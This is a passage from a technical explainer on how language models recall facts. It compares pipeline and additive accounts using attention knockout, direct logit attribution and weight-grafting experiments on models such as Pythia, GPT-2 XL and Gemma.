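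Separate evidence supports each part of the sequence. A linear classifier built from the weights of the layer-16 head, with no further training, picked the right sport for 98% of the athletes, compared with 100% for the full model. The same classifier was already about 90% accurate when applied after layer 6. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards did little damage, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. With the later attention removed and all the text before the name deleted, accuracy was still 85% after layer 6 and reached 94% with more MLP layers.

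The model therefore looks up an athlete's sport whether or not the preceding text mentions sport, as the enrichment step predicts. But earlier text can change what the model looks up. Niwa and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on dated prompts like the earlier one about Cristiano Ronaldo. Using attention knockout, they found that blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year in early to middle layers hurt the prediction. When they moved the vector at the subject's last token from a 2010 prompt to a 2020 prompt, the logit for the 2010 team rose, the logit for the 2020 team fell, and the logits for the player's other teams changed little. In these prompts, enrichment had already done part of the selection that Geva and colleagues assign to extraction.

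The lookup in layers 2 to 6 is itself partly a chain. In the simplest possible design, many neurons would each detect full names independently, and the MLPs would work in parallel and add up their results. The Google DeepMind team tested this by replacing what each MLP receives from an earlier one with an average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. They also measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the separate parts would predict:

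excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) − f(Keith Jordan) + f(Keith Smith)

In practice, they averaged over many other names. The excess is 0 if the neuron adds up the parts and positive if it works like an AND gate. In the median case, only about 23% of the excess in neurons that feed the layer-16 head came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier MLPs must have begun to combine the names.

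Other results look more like a sum of independent contributions. The athlete's sport became gradually easier to read over these layers. One neuron in layer 5 responds more to baseball players, and removing it raised the model's loss on prompts about them from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies existing baseball information and partly adds its own. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each fact. Subject enrichment may therefore be a collection of separate lookups, and damage to one need not affect the others.

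Limiting the choice to three sports also leaves out part of the task, because a circuit can separate basketball from baseball without being the reason the model names a sport at all. The team guessed that the golf example raises the logits of all sports. If so, even this chain relies on a separate contribution that does not depend on the athlete.

### Whether each step is necessary

In a strict pipeline, extraction should fail if the last token cannot attend to the subject or the relation. Geva and colleagues measured extraction while blocking the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt. The table shows the share of prompts in which the attention output of at least one layer still yielded the answer.

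| What the last token cannot attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All tokens outside the subject, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| The subject's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject or the relation substantially lowers the extraction rate, so extraction depends on both. But extraction still occurs in roughly 30 to 45% of prompts. The rate falls to zero when the last token can attend only to the first token, so the method can detect complete failure.

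The surviving cases have several possible explanations. Information about the subject may have leaked to other tokens, in which case the subject is still necessary and the test did not fully remove it. The model may be able to guess a common answer from the rest of the sentence. It may also have backup routes, such as the alternative layer paths that Hochman and colleagues describe. The table does not distinguish between these explanations, so it neither establishes strict necessity nor rules it out.

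The drops in probability are similarly inconclusive. If blocking the subject cuts the answer's probability by 60%, from 50% to 20%, its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4. This is a loss of about 1.4 logits relative to the other tokens, which removing one term from a sum could easily cause. An average drop of 60% could also combine prompts where recall fails completely with others where it barely changes.

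The order of arrival does not show that the steps depend on each other either. Relation information may arrive first because the model uses it to select an attribute from the subject. But the same order would appear if the relation first raised the logits of all countries and the subject later raised those of Italy and Rome. The probability experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because it blocked the subject and the relation only separately. Extraction events cannot distinguish them either, because Geva and colleagues projected the summed output of all the attention heads in a layer. One head could contribute the countries and another the facts about the Colosseum, and Italy would rank first only in the sum.

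Some of the extraction results even favour a sum. In at least a fifth of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no single attention or MLP output at the last token ranked the answer first in any layer. The model still answered correctly, so the right answer must have come first only after the model added several contributions together.

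## Recall as a sum of independent contributions

Chughtai and colleagues first stated the additive account in full in 2024. They accepted that early layers load facts about the subject into its last token, and studied how later components turn those facts into an answer. They argued that several components each promote a range of attributes, many of them wrong, and that the right answer ranks first because several of them promote it. On the pipeline account, by contrast, attention picks out the one attribute that matches the relation.

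Most of the researchers' evidence comes from testing Pythia 2.8B on 106 hand-written prompts. The prompts cover 10 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the sport an athlete plays. They kept a prompt only if the answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first.

### What counts as additive

Additivity, as defined earlier, requires that several components each raise the correct logit directly and independently, that they differ in kind, and that they reinforce one another on the correct answer. Chughtai and colleagues use the mean-centred logit, which is the logit minus its average over the vocabulary, so a component that raises every token's logit equally does not change this measure.

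To tell kinds of component apart, they use two sets of attributes. For a subject s and a relation r,

S = {a : some relation r′ links s to a}

R = {a : r links some subject s′ to a}

For the Colosseum prompt, S includes Italy, Rome and ruins, and R includes Italy, Albania and Greece. A component that promotes S does something different from one that promotes R, but two components that both promote R may be nearly identical.

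Wrong attributes from both sets rank high in the model's output. On the Colosseum prompt, Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the order was France, Belgium, Paris. Rome and Paris are not countries, so a mechanism that extracted only the country should not promote them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may represent Rome and Italy in similar ways. But some of the high-ranking attributes have little to do with the answer. On a prompt about the university where Alan Turing was a professor, "computer science" came 14th and "Bletchley Park" 30th.

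In the earlier divisibility example, separate circuits test for divisibility by 2 and by 3, each adding 1 to the score if the number passes. The numbers 4 and 9 score 1 and fall short of the bias of 1.5, while 6 scores 2 and passes. The comparison with the bias checks for both properties, so neither circuit has to. A model that instead memorized which numbers are divisible by 6 would not be additive. In factual recall, adding support for the attributes in S to support for those in R can likewise single out Italy, although no component works out which attributes are in both sets.

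Such a sum also supports wrong answers, but this has little effect on the model's prediction. For example, a wrong answer whose logit is 5 below the right answer's is less than 1% as likely. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training favours sums of shallow circuits. Earlier work on toy models supports this, but nobody had shown it in a real language model.

### Direct logit attribution

To measure what each component adds, the researchers used direct logit attribution, an existing technique that converts a component's output into logits. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If e is the initial vector at the last token, and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs there, the final vector is

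x = e + c₁ + … + cₙ

The model normalizes this vector and multiplies it by its output matrix. Let u(v) be the column of that matrix for token v, and let σ be the number by which layer normalization divides the vector. Apart from a constant for each token, the logit is

z(v) = u(v)·x / σ = u(v)·e / σ + u(v)·c₁ / σ + … + u(v)·cₙ / σ

Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution to one token.

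Chughtai and colleagues extended the technique to split a head's contribution according to the tokens it reads. A head's output is a weighted sum over token positions. If α(k) is its attention to position k, x(k) is the normalized vector there, and W is the head's fixed matrix, then

u(v)·c / σ = Σ α(k) u(v)·W x(k) / σ, summed over positions k

Summing the terms for the subject's tokens gives the subject's part of the contribution, and summing those for the relation's tokens gives the relation's part. For example, head 22 in layer 23 adds about 1.26 to the logit of Italy on the Colosseum prompt, with 0.96 from the subject and 0.30 from the relation.

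The split identifies the position that a head reads, but not where the information there came from. An earlier head may already have copied facts about the Colosseum to the word "country". The researchers warn that this makes the method less reliable on long prompts, where information has more chances to move between positions. Still, such a score can find heads that attention weights miss. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses one to detect heads that transform what they read instead of copying it.

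### Four mechanisms in Pythia 2.8B

For each relation, the researchers averaged each attention head's contributions to the correct answer over all prompts with that relation. They called the head a subject head if its subject part was more than 10 times its relation part, a relation head if its relation part was more than 10 times its subject part, and a mixed head otherwise. MLPs at the last token are the fourth mechanism.

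**Subject heads** read attributes in S from the enriched subject and promote them, largely regardless of the question. For example, head 17 in layer 22 attends strongly to Michael Jordan's name and copies his sport from it, whichever relation follows. It therefore promotes "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. The model can still answer correctly because other heads copy Jordan's country from the same enriched subject and further components promote countries in general.

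The researchers tested what a subject head copies by applying its matrix and the output matrix to the vector at the subject's last token, which gives the tokens the head would promote if it attended only to that position. Head 2 in layer 17 promotes "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "USA" and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan. A head that promotes "basketball" for Jordan and "tennis" for Roger Federer promotes "fight" for the Colosseum. Another promotes "Italy" for the Colosseum but "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because his surname is also the name of a country. Each head therefore has its own category of facts, which may not suit the question. These lookups also run only from subject to attribute, which may help explain the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to infer "B is A".

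**Relation heads** read the relation and promote many attributes in R. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the strongest relation head gave its highest scores to "territory", "territories" and "countries". "England" came fifth and "France" eleventh. To test whether these heads depend on the subject, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five with their outputs on a prompt about a different subject. On sports prompts, this did not reduce performance on average. On country prompts, it slightly reduced the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer.

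In Pythia 6.9B, by contrast, one relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation. When the researchers blocked the relation tokens from attending to the name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player, so an earlier head had evidently copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". Chughtai and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models use more sophisticated circuits.

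**Mixed heads** make both kinds of contribution at once. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 makes these contributions:

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| games | Below 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.35 |

The relation part ranks "games" first, and the subject part shifts the total towards "basketball". The two parts are not fully independent, because some subject information reaches the relation tokens even in Pythia 2.8B. When the researchers blocked this flow of information on the Colosseum prompt, Italy dropped from first to 16th in the relation part of head 22 in layer 23, but the same head did not change on the Eiffel Tower and Taj Mahal prompts.

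The boundary between mixed heads and subject heads is also somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. Head 8 in layer 26 counts as mixed, but its subject part is about 9 times its relation part for Italy on the Colosseum prompt and about 20 times for France on the Eiffel Tower prompt. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) rebuilt the classification, since the original code was not public, and used it to study models during continued training. This reuse shows that the classes are useful, but it is weak evidence for the additive account, because the ratio places every head in one of the three classes regardless of how the model works.

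**MLPs at the last token** promote R in general and often support the correct answer less than the alternatives. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the tokens they promoted most included Niger, Georgia and the first part of Burkina Faso, and France was not in the top 50. The researchers studied only part of what these MLPs do. They found that the MLPs' output depends on the subject for some relations, but did not explain those cases.

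### How the contributions combine

The table shows an idealized sum for the Colosseum prompt, with invented numbers and only four possible answers. The last column is the probability the model would assign to Italy if it used only that row.

| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | France | Niger | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 29% |
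| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 34% |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Sum | 6.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 75% |

No single mechanism ranks Italy first, but their sum does. No single mechanism is necessary in this example either, since Italy still comes first when any one of them is removed. Removing the subject heads lowers Italy's probability from 75% to 43%. The model gets the answer wrong only when more is removed, such as both the subject heads and the mixed heads. Pythia 2.8B has real components that don't rank the correct answer first on their own. On the Colosseum prompt, for example, head 8 in layer 26 adds 1.21 to Rome and only 1.07 to Italy.

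Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's mean-centred logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the answer's logit.

The researchers also ablated each mechanism and measured the increase in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Because self-repair can hide the effect of an ordinary ablation, they removed only each mechanism's direct path to the logits and left its effect on later components intact. The table shows the increase for three of the eight relations they reported.

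| Relation | Loss before | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For countries, all four mechanisms matter a great deal. The model gives the correct answer a probability of about 60% (a loss of 0.51), which falls to under 2% without relation heads. In the other rows, some mechanisms matter much less. On the sports prompts, removing subject heads lowers the probability only from about 51% to 45%, probably because mixed heads supply most of the information about the athlete. For macronutrients, such as the carbohydrates in pasta, relation heads make little difference. The data therefore support a sum of several contributions,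 but not the stronger claim that all four mechanisms are important for every relation.

### What the sum leaves out

The architecture guarantees that direct contributions to a logit add up, so direct attribution would produce a sum even for a perfect pipeline, in which the last head extracts the right country and nothing else. Evidence for the additive account must therefore support the other parts of its definition: that there are several contributions, that they differ in kind, and that they don't depend on one another. Removing direct paths shows how large the contributions are, but not whether they are independent.

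Direct attribution also leaves out the effects that components have through other components. The early MLPs that enrich the subject write their output at the subject's last token, so their direct contribution at the prompt's last token is zero. But subject heads can copy Italy from the Colosseum's vector only if something has put it there. If enrichment failed, both the subject heads and the mixed heads would lose most of their useful output. The additive account therefore keeps the first step of the pipeline. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) accordingly treats the additive account as a refinement of the three-step picture.

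The two accounts disagree mainly about what happens after enrichment. In simplified form, the pipeline account makes the logit of an attribute a joint function of the subject and the relation, and the additive account splits it into two:

pipeline: z(a) = f(enriched subject, relation)

sum: z(a) = g(enriched subject) + h(relation)

If the contributions are independent, changing the relation should not alter what the heads take from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found some exceptions. Head 2 in layer 17, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. This is the selective extraction that Geva and colleagues proposed. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such heads, all for facts about countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples.

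Layer normalization complicates this further. The sum is exact for a given σ, but σ depends on the whole vector, so removing one component changes the scaling of all the others. Suppose Italy's terms add up to 100 before scaling and σ is 10, which gives a logit of 10. A component that supplies 20 of the 100 has a direct attribution of 2. If removing it also lowers σ to 9.5, the new logit is 80 / 9.5, or about 8.4, so the logit falls by only about 1.6.

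*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of general text. On average, direct attribution missed the true direct effect by 49% of its typical size. The error disappeared in a version of the model finetuned to work without layer normalization. The exact 18 to 30% shares in Pythia are therefore doubtful estimates of what the model would lose. The order of the tokens that a component promotes is more reliable, because dividing all its contributions by the same σ doesn't change their order.

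Another weakness is the dataset, which has roughly 6 to 15 subjects per relation and mostly uses common words, such as sports and countries, as attributes. The researchers say that individual components are harder to interpret for less common words, although the additive account still holds. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but studied those models only briefly.

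### Evidence from later work

Other researchers have confirmed that the relation tokens do more than steer attention. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL but added noise to the relation instead of the subject. Activity at the relation's last token mattered most. Attributes that fit the relation built up there from the first layer to the middle and later ones, and blocking MLPs reduced this buildup more than blocking attention did. GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed similar trends. These results fit a contribution that promotes R, but they do not show that the contribution is independent of the subject, because the relation's last token usually comes after the subject and can attend to it.

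The MLPs at the last token may depend on the subject more than the simple sum allows. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers, such as the cities in a country, and compared the MLPs' output with and without attention from the last token to the subject. Later MLPs promoted the correct answers more when that attention was intact, so they were using information about the subject and not just promoting every city.

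There is also evidence that the relation changes how heads attend to the subject. Niwa and colleagues tested this on their dated prompts, such as the one about Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010. Swapping the relation shifted attention to the subject's last token between heads much more than swapping the year did. They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to that token was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what those heads copied from it. This changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for randomly chosen heads with contributions of similar size. In these models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the relation's effect on attention is clearly more than a marginal exception. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and either could explain the difference in their results.

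Popovič and Färber's results leave this question open. They used the same split by source token in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expressed. Classifiers given the full contributions of individual heads were about 90% accurate. Those given only the part that came from the subject's last token were about 65% accurate, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If heads copied the same attributes whatever the question, that part should contain little information about the relation. But the type of subject may reveal the relation, since a text about a star is likely to concern its constellation. The prompts also gave the model the rest of the sentence in advance, so the subject's vector could already encode the relation.

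A simple sum of S and R cannot answer some questions, such as which club Ronaldo played for in a given year. He has played for both Real Madrid and Juventus, so both clubs are attributes of the subject and possible answers to the relation. Adding the two sets supports both clubs, and only the year determines which is correct. Chughtai and colleagues largely avoided this problem because most of their athletes play only one sport and their landmarks are in only one country.

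Niwa and colleagues tested directly whether the two routes for the year add up. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the year, then restored access for the subject's tokens, for the last token, or for both. For each condition they measured the gain in the right club's logit lead over a club from another year. If the routes add,

gain(subject route) + gain(direct route) = gain(both routes)

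The sum was within 5% of the joint gain in three of the models and 7% below it in the fourth, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. This is better evidence than direct attribution, because the researchers changed what the model could read and let all the later layers respond. But it covers only part of recall. The experiment measured one club's lead over another, which leaves out anything that promotes all clubs equally. The two routes together also produced only 69 to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on other tokens having access to the year.

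Both routes helped in 73 to 82% of the prompts where at least one did. How much each contributed depended on the relation. The subject route supplied 64 to 75% of the combined gain for questions about who held which political office, but 20 to 46% for questions about sports teams.

Each route has its own steps. On the subject route, the year first changes the subject's vector, and attention then carries the result to the last token. To study the direct route, the researchers took what attention carries from the year to the last token in one prompt and inserted it into a prompt with a different year. This recovered 37 to 49% of the difference between the two prompts' logit leads, but at most 1% when they held the MLPs at the last token fixed. Attention brings in the year, and the signal favours the right club only after the MLPs process it. The MLP step is therefore necessary within the direct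 route, even though the model adds the two routes together.

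## Weight grafting by token position

Weight grafting changes a model's weights, whereas the experiments described so far change the vectors those weights process. Researchers finetune a pretrained model (train it further on a small set of examples), then build a hybrid that uses the finetuned weights in some places and the pretrained weights everywhere else. If the hybrid recalls a fact that only the finetuned model learned, the finetuned weights in those places are enough to retrieve it. Researchers have used this method to identify two pathways for recalling new facts, one at the subject's tokens and one at the last token before the answer.

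### Static grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used grafting to find which weights hold a skill that a model acquires in finetuning. Let θ_pre be the list of pretrained weights, θ_ft the same list after finetuning, and γ a mask that assigns 0 or 1 to each weight. The hybrid's weights are

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

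where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For example, if finetuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the hybrid uses 0.34 where the mask is 1 and 0.30 where it is 0.

The researchers looked for a very small mask that preserves the finetuned model's performance. They started with the weights that changed most in finetuning, then adjusted the mask by gradient descent to reduce the hybrid's errors on the task. In RoBERTa, a model often used to classify text, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01% of the total) recovered over 95% of the finetuned accuracy on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Without the adjustment, masks of this size did much worse, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance.

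Weights outside the mask keep their pretrained values. When the researchers set them to zero instead, the hybrid failed even with 90% of the finetuned weights in place. As with zero ablation, zero is not a neutral value. Small grafts also failed after finetuning with the AdamW optimizer, unless the researchers added a penalty on the total change in the weights. Whether a skill is concentrated in a few weights or spread over many may therefore vary between finetuned models.

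A static mask is the same at every token, so grafting an MLP's weights in the Colosseum prompt changes both its enrichment of the subject at "Colosseum" and whatever it does at "of", just before the answer. Separating the two effects requires a graft that varies by position.

### Dynamic grafting

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, made the mask depend on the token. This was an early version of *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which the group published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. For each component c, such as one layer's MLP or one of its weight matrices, and each token position t, the hybrid uses

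θ_c(t) = θ_c^ft if γ_c(t) = 1

θ_c(t) = θ_c^pre if γ_c(t) = 0

The algorithm processes the prompt one token at a time:

1. Load the chosen weights for the first token and run it through all the layers.
2. Store the keys and values that the attention heads compute there. Later positions use a key to decide how much to attend to this position, and the value is what they copy from it.
3. Load the chosen weights for the next token and run it, with its attention heads reading the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens.
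4. Repeat up to the last token, then compute the logits.

Language models normally keep this store, the KV cache, to avoid repeating calculations. In dynamic grafting, it also preserves the effects of each graft. If the model uses finetuned weights only on the tokens of a name, the pretrained attention heads at later tokens still read the keys and values that those weights produced. The graft can affect the answer only through those keys and values.

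Grafting avoids the overwriting problem of activation patching because it leaves a component's input alone. Let x be the vector that a component reads in the pretrained model and x′ the vector at the same place in the finetuned model. The component computes f_pre with its pretrained weights and f_ft with its finetuned ones. After the component has added its output, the residual stream contains

pretrained model: x + f_pre(x)

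output patched from the finetuned model: x + f_ft(x′)

weights grafted: x + f_ft(x)

The patched output depends on x′, which may already contain the new fact. The grafted component instead receives x, which contains only what the hybrid has computed so far. If the fact first appears in the grafted component's output, that component's finetuned weights must have helped retrieve it.

The drawback is that neither model computes f_ft(x) in normal use. Finetuning could change the internal vectors so much that the finetuned and pretrained parts no longer work together, and the hybrid would then produce nonsense.

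In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that swapping weights and swapping activations can identify different components. They copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time from instruction-tuned Llama models into the base versions, using the same graft at every token. They measured how far this restored an internal vector associated with following an instruction, such as writing in capital letters. On that task, activation swaps ranked heads in the middle layers highest, while weight swaps favoured neurons in early layers.

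Removing the top-ranked heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average, about 35% of these neurons were among those the weight swaps had found. This suggests that the heads mainly pass on a signal that the neurons help create. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters, but the experiments concerned instructions rather than facts.

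### The experiment on film facts

Nief and colleagues tested four models: Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers). They finetuned each model on statements that two actors had starred in a film together. In each statement, the first actor is the subject, co-starring is the relation, and the second actor is the attribute.

They built three datasets, each from 1,000 synthetic film records:

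- Invented films with real actors, which provide the main results.
- Invented films with invented actors, so the pretrained model knows nothing about the names.
- Real films with real actors but shuffled casts, so the new facts conflict with what the model may already know. One example puts Keanu Reeves in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep.

The researchers generated up to five short articles and five question-and-answer texts from each record. They then tested the models on prompts such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" and measured top-5 accuracy on the first token of the co-star's name, partly because a name can begin with several plausible tokens, such as "R", "Rob" and "Robert".

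In position grafting, the hybrid uses either all the finetuned weights at a token or none of them. The method works even if finetuning changes many weights, as it can with AdamW, the optimizer the group used. In most of the experiments, the hybrid uses the pretrained output matrix to convert the final vector into logits, so changes to that matrix during finetuning cannot explain a successful graft.

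If the new fact is that Reeves starred with Streep, the prompt has three parts: the name ("Reeves"), the middle ("starred in a movie") and the last token ("with"). Each part can use either finetuned or pretrained weights, and the experiment tested all eight combinations.

When the finetuned weights are used only at the name, the model can add information about Streep to the vectors at "Keanu Reeves". The rest of the prompt runs on pretrained weights, which were not trained on this fact. The hybrid model succeeds only if its existing extraction mechanism can retrieve Streep from the vectors at the name. Nief and colleagues call this the enrichment pathway.

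When only the token "with" gets finetuned weights, the pretrained model processes everything before it. The vectors at the name may encode who Reeves is and which films he really made, but not the link to Streep. The finetuned weights at "with" have to retrieve that link from his identity. This is the final-token pathway, called "recall".

Grafting finetuned weights at the name and "with" makes both pathways available. The complement uses finetuned weights only at "starred in a movie". Those tokens can attend to the name and might retrieve Streep, but the model would then have to use pretrained weights at "with" to read the answer from them. The other two complements graft everything except the name, or everything except "with", and test whether the model can still recall the fact without finetuned weights at that position.

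Each account of recall makes a different prediction:

| Account | Name only | Last token only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, where finetuning changes only enrichment | Recall | Failure | Recall |
| Pipeline, where finetuning changes both enrichment and extraction, and both changes are necessary | Failure | Failure | Recall |
| Sum of two contributions | Partial gain in logit | Partial gain in logit | Full gain in logit |
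| Two complete backups | Recall | Recall | Recall |

The table below gives the results for the main dataset on prompts like the one about Reeves.

| Weights at "Keanu Reeves" | Weights at "starred in a movie" | Weights at "with" | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | Pretrained | Near zero |
| Finetuned | Finetuned | Finetuned | 100% in Gemma |
| Finetuned | Pretrained | Pretrained | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
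| Pretrained | Pretrained | Finetuned | 53% in Gemma |
| Finetuned | Pretrained | Finetuned | Full or nearly full recovery in all four models |
| Pretrained | Finetuned | Pretrained | Near zero in all four models |
| Pretrained | Finetuned | Finetuned | Higher than with "with" alone, except in Gemma |
| Finetuned | Finetuned | Pretrained | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

The final-token pathway was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Nief and colleagues suggest this is because the newer models have more expressive attention mechanisms, but the models also differ in training data and other aspects of their design. GPT-2 XL appeared to have the strongest enrichment pathway, possibly because it has the most layers.

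### Implications for the two accounts

In about half of the Gemma prompts, grafting at the last token alone was enough for the model to identify the co-star, even though the weights that processed the name had not been trained on the fact. Enrichment with the new fact is therefore not always necessary, which contradicts a strict pipeline in which every new fact has to enter at the subject.

The pretrained weights still have to combine "Keanu" and "Reeves" into a vector that identifies the actor, so this result does not show that the model can do without processing the subject. The final-token pathway is probably also a short sequence of steps, in which attention brings the actor's identity to "with" and later components convert it into the co-star. Niwa and colleagues found a similar sequence in their dated prompts, where MLPs at the last token had to process the year before the model could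 favour the right club. Grafting individual components at the last token gives more direct evidence about these steps.

A pipeline could recall the fact even when the finetuned weights are grafted only at the actor's name. The pretrained model has learned about many real co-stars, so it may already have a general mechanism for extracting a co-star from an actor's vector. If finetuning adds Streep to Reeves's vector in a form this mechanism can already use, the model can extract her without further training. Geva and colleagues' three-step account would predict this result. An additive model could also produce it if the name's contribution were large enough by itself.

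Recall fails when only the middle has finetuned weights, which suggests that it needs at least one of the two pathways. This graft removes both pathways at once, so testing whether each is necessary requires the other two complements, which each remove only one. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, accuracy was near zero when everything except the last token had finetuned weights. On this prompt, then, these three models seem to need finetuned weights at the last token almost every time, even when the name has been enriched.

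However, those weights may supply something other than the fact, such as a tendency, learned in finetuning, to continue this kind of sentence with an actor's name. Without that tendency, the model might rank other words above "Streep" even if it had retrieved the fact. The 53% for the last token alone in Gemma is stronger evidence that the last token can supply the fact itself, because no other part of that hybrid was trained on it.

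The pathways also seem to help each other in Gemma. Finetuned weights at the name and in the middle achieve almost nothing without the last token, but adding the name to the last token raises accuracy from the last token's 53% to nearly 100%. This could mean that finetuned weights at "with" are better at extracting what the finetuned weights put at the name, as in a pipeline. It could also be a sum in which the name's contribution is too small to bring the answer into the top five by itself, but large enough when the answer is already close. Telling these apart would require a comparison like the one Kadu and colleagues made for two attention heads, here using the answer's logit with neither graft, each graft alone, and both. Nief and colleagues mainly report top-5 accuracy and the answer's average rank, which are not enough to do this. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can retrieve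 a new fact in two places, but not whether the contributions from those places add up.

### Other prompts, data and models

In the Reeves prompt, the last token is also the preposition that belongs to the relation, so either its position or its meaning could explain its importance. To test which, the researchers used a second prompt: "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Keanu Reeves? A: An actor named". The last token again mattered, although "named" is not part of the relation. In this prompt, the relation comes before Reeves's name, so the name's tokens can attend to it, which they cannot do in the first prompt.

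The results were also similar for all three datasets. The final-token pathway works for invented actors as well as famous ones, so it does not seem to rely on information about the actor learned in pretraining.

The strength of each pathway depends on how the model was trained. The researchers repeated the experiment with a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay, and 10,000 extra examples from web text and film reviews to reduce forgetting. The overall pattern was the same, but each pathway alone was weaker.

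The same weakening appeared when Gemma was finetuned on real text, consisting of twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model and five rephrased versions of each article. Grafting the actor and the last token together still recovered nearly all of the finetuned performance, and grafting everything else did no better than the pretrained model. Each pathway alone recovered only some of the performance, less than on the synthetic data. This test is less controlled because the model may have seen announcements of some of the films in pretraining. Even so, a model's ability to use one pathway alone may partly result from intensive training on repetitive text.

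The closest independent evidence comes from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They finetuned OLMo-7B, a model with 32 layers, on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". For each attention head or MLP at each token position, they estimated how much the answer's log-probability would rise if that component alone had its finetuned weights:

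score(C) = R(finetuned weights in C only) − R(pretrained model)

Here R is a measure of success, such as the log-probability of the right answer. This is a dynamic graft of one component at one token, which the researchers approximated with gradients instead of running every graft. They computed the scores on questions that combine a new fact with an old one. Scores were high in early and middle MLPs at the name's tokens when the new fact came first in the chain of reasoning, and in late MLPs at the last token when it came second. Nief and colleagues identified roughly the same two places with whole-position grafts.

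Feng and colleagues also froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during finetuning, so that only the other layers could learn. In both cases, the right answer ranked first among the options for every fact in the training data. Without finetuning, about nine options ranked above it on average. Either group of layers can therefore store new facts well enough for direct recall. But freezing forces training to store the facts in the remaining layers, so this does not show that a model finetuned without freezing keeps a complete copy in both groups.

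### Limits of the evidence

Top-5 accuracy can count an answer as recalled when the model strongly prefers another name. Nief and colleagues list the probabilities for five randomly sampled Gemma prompts with finetuned weights only at the last token. Four of the five count as correct, but the right name ranked first in only one:

| First token of the right name | Probability | Rank | Highest-scoring token |
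|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | 70.6% | 1 | Jennifer (70.6%) |
| Elizabeth | 4.0% | 4 | Julie (49.5%) |
| Heather | 3.5% | 2 | Ly (91.6%) |
| Marcia | 1.7% | Below 10 | John (15.2%) |
| Uta | 0.8% | 5 | John (90.1%) |

Five examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the 53% is not the share of prompts in which the hybrid would output the right name. The final-token pathway may often make the right co-star's name more likely without making it the most likely output, as a contribution to a sum would.

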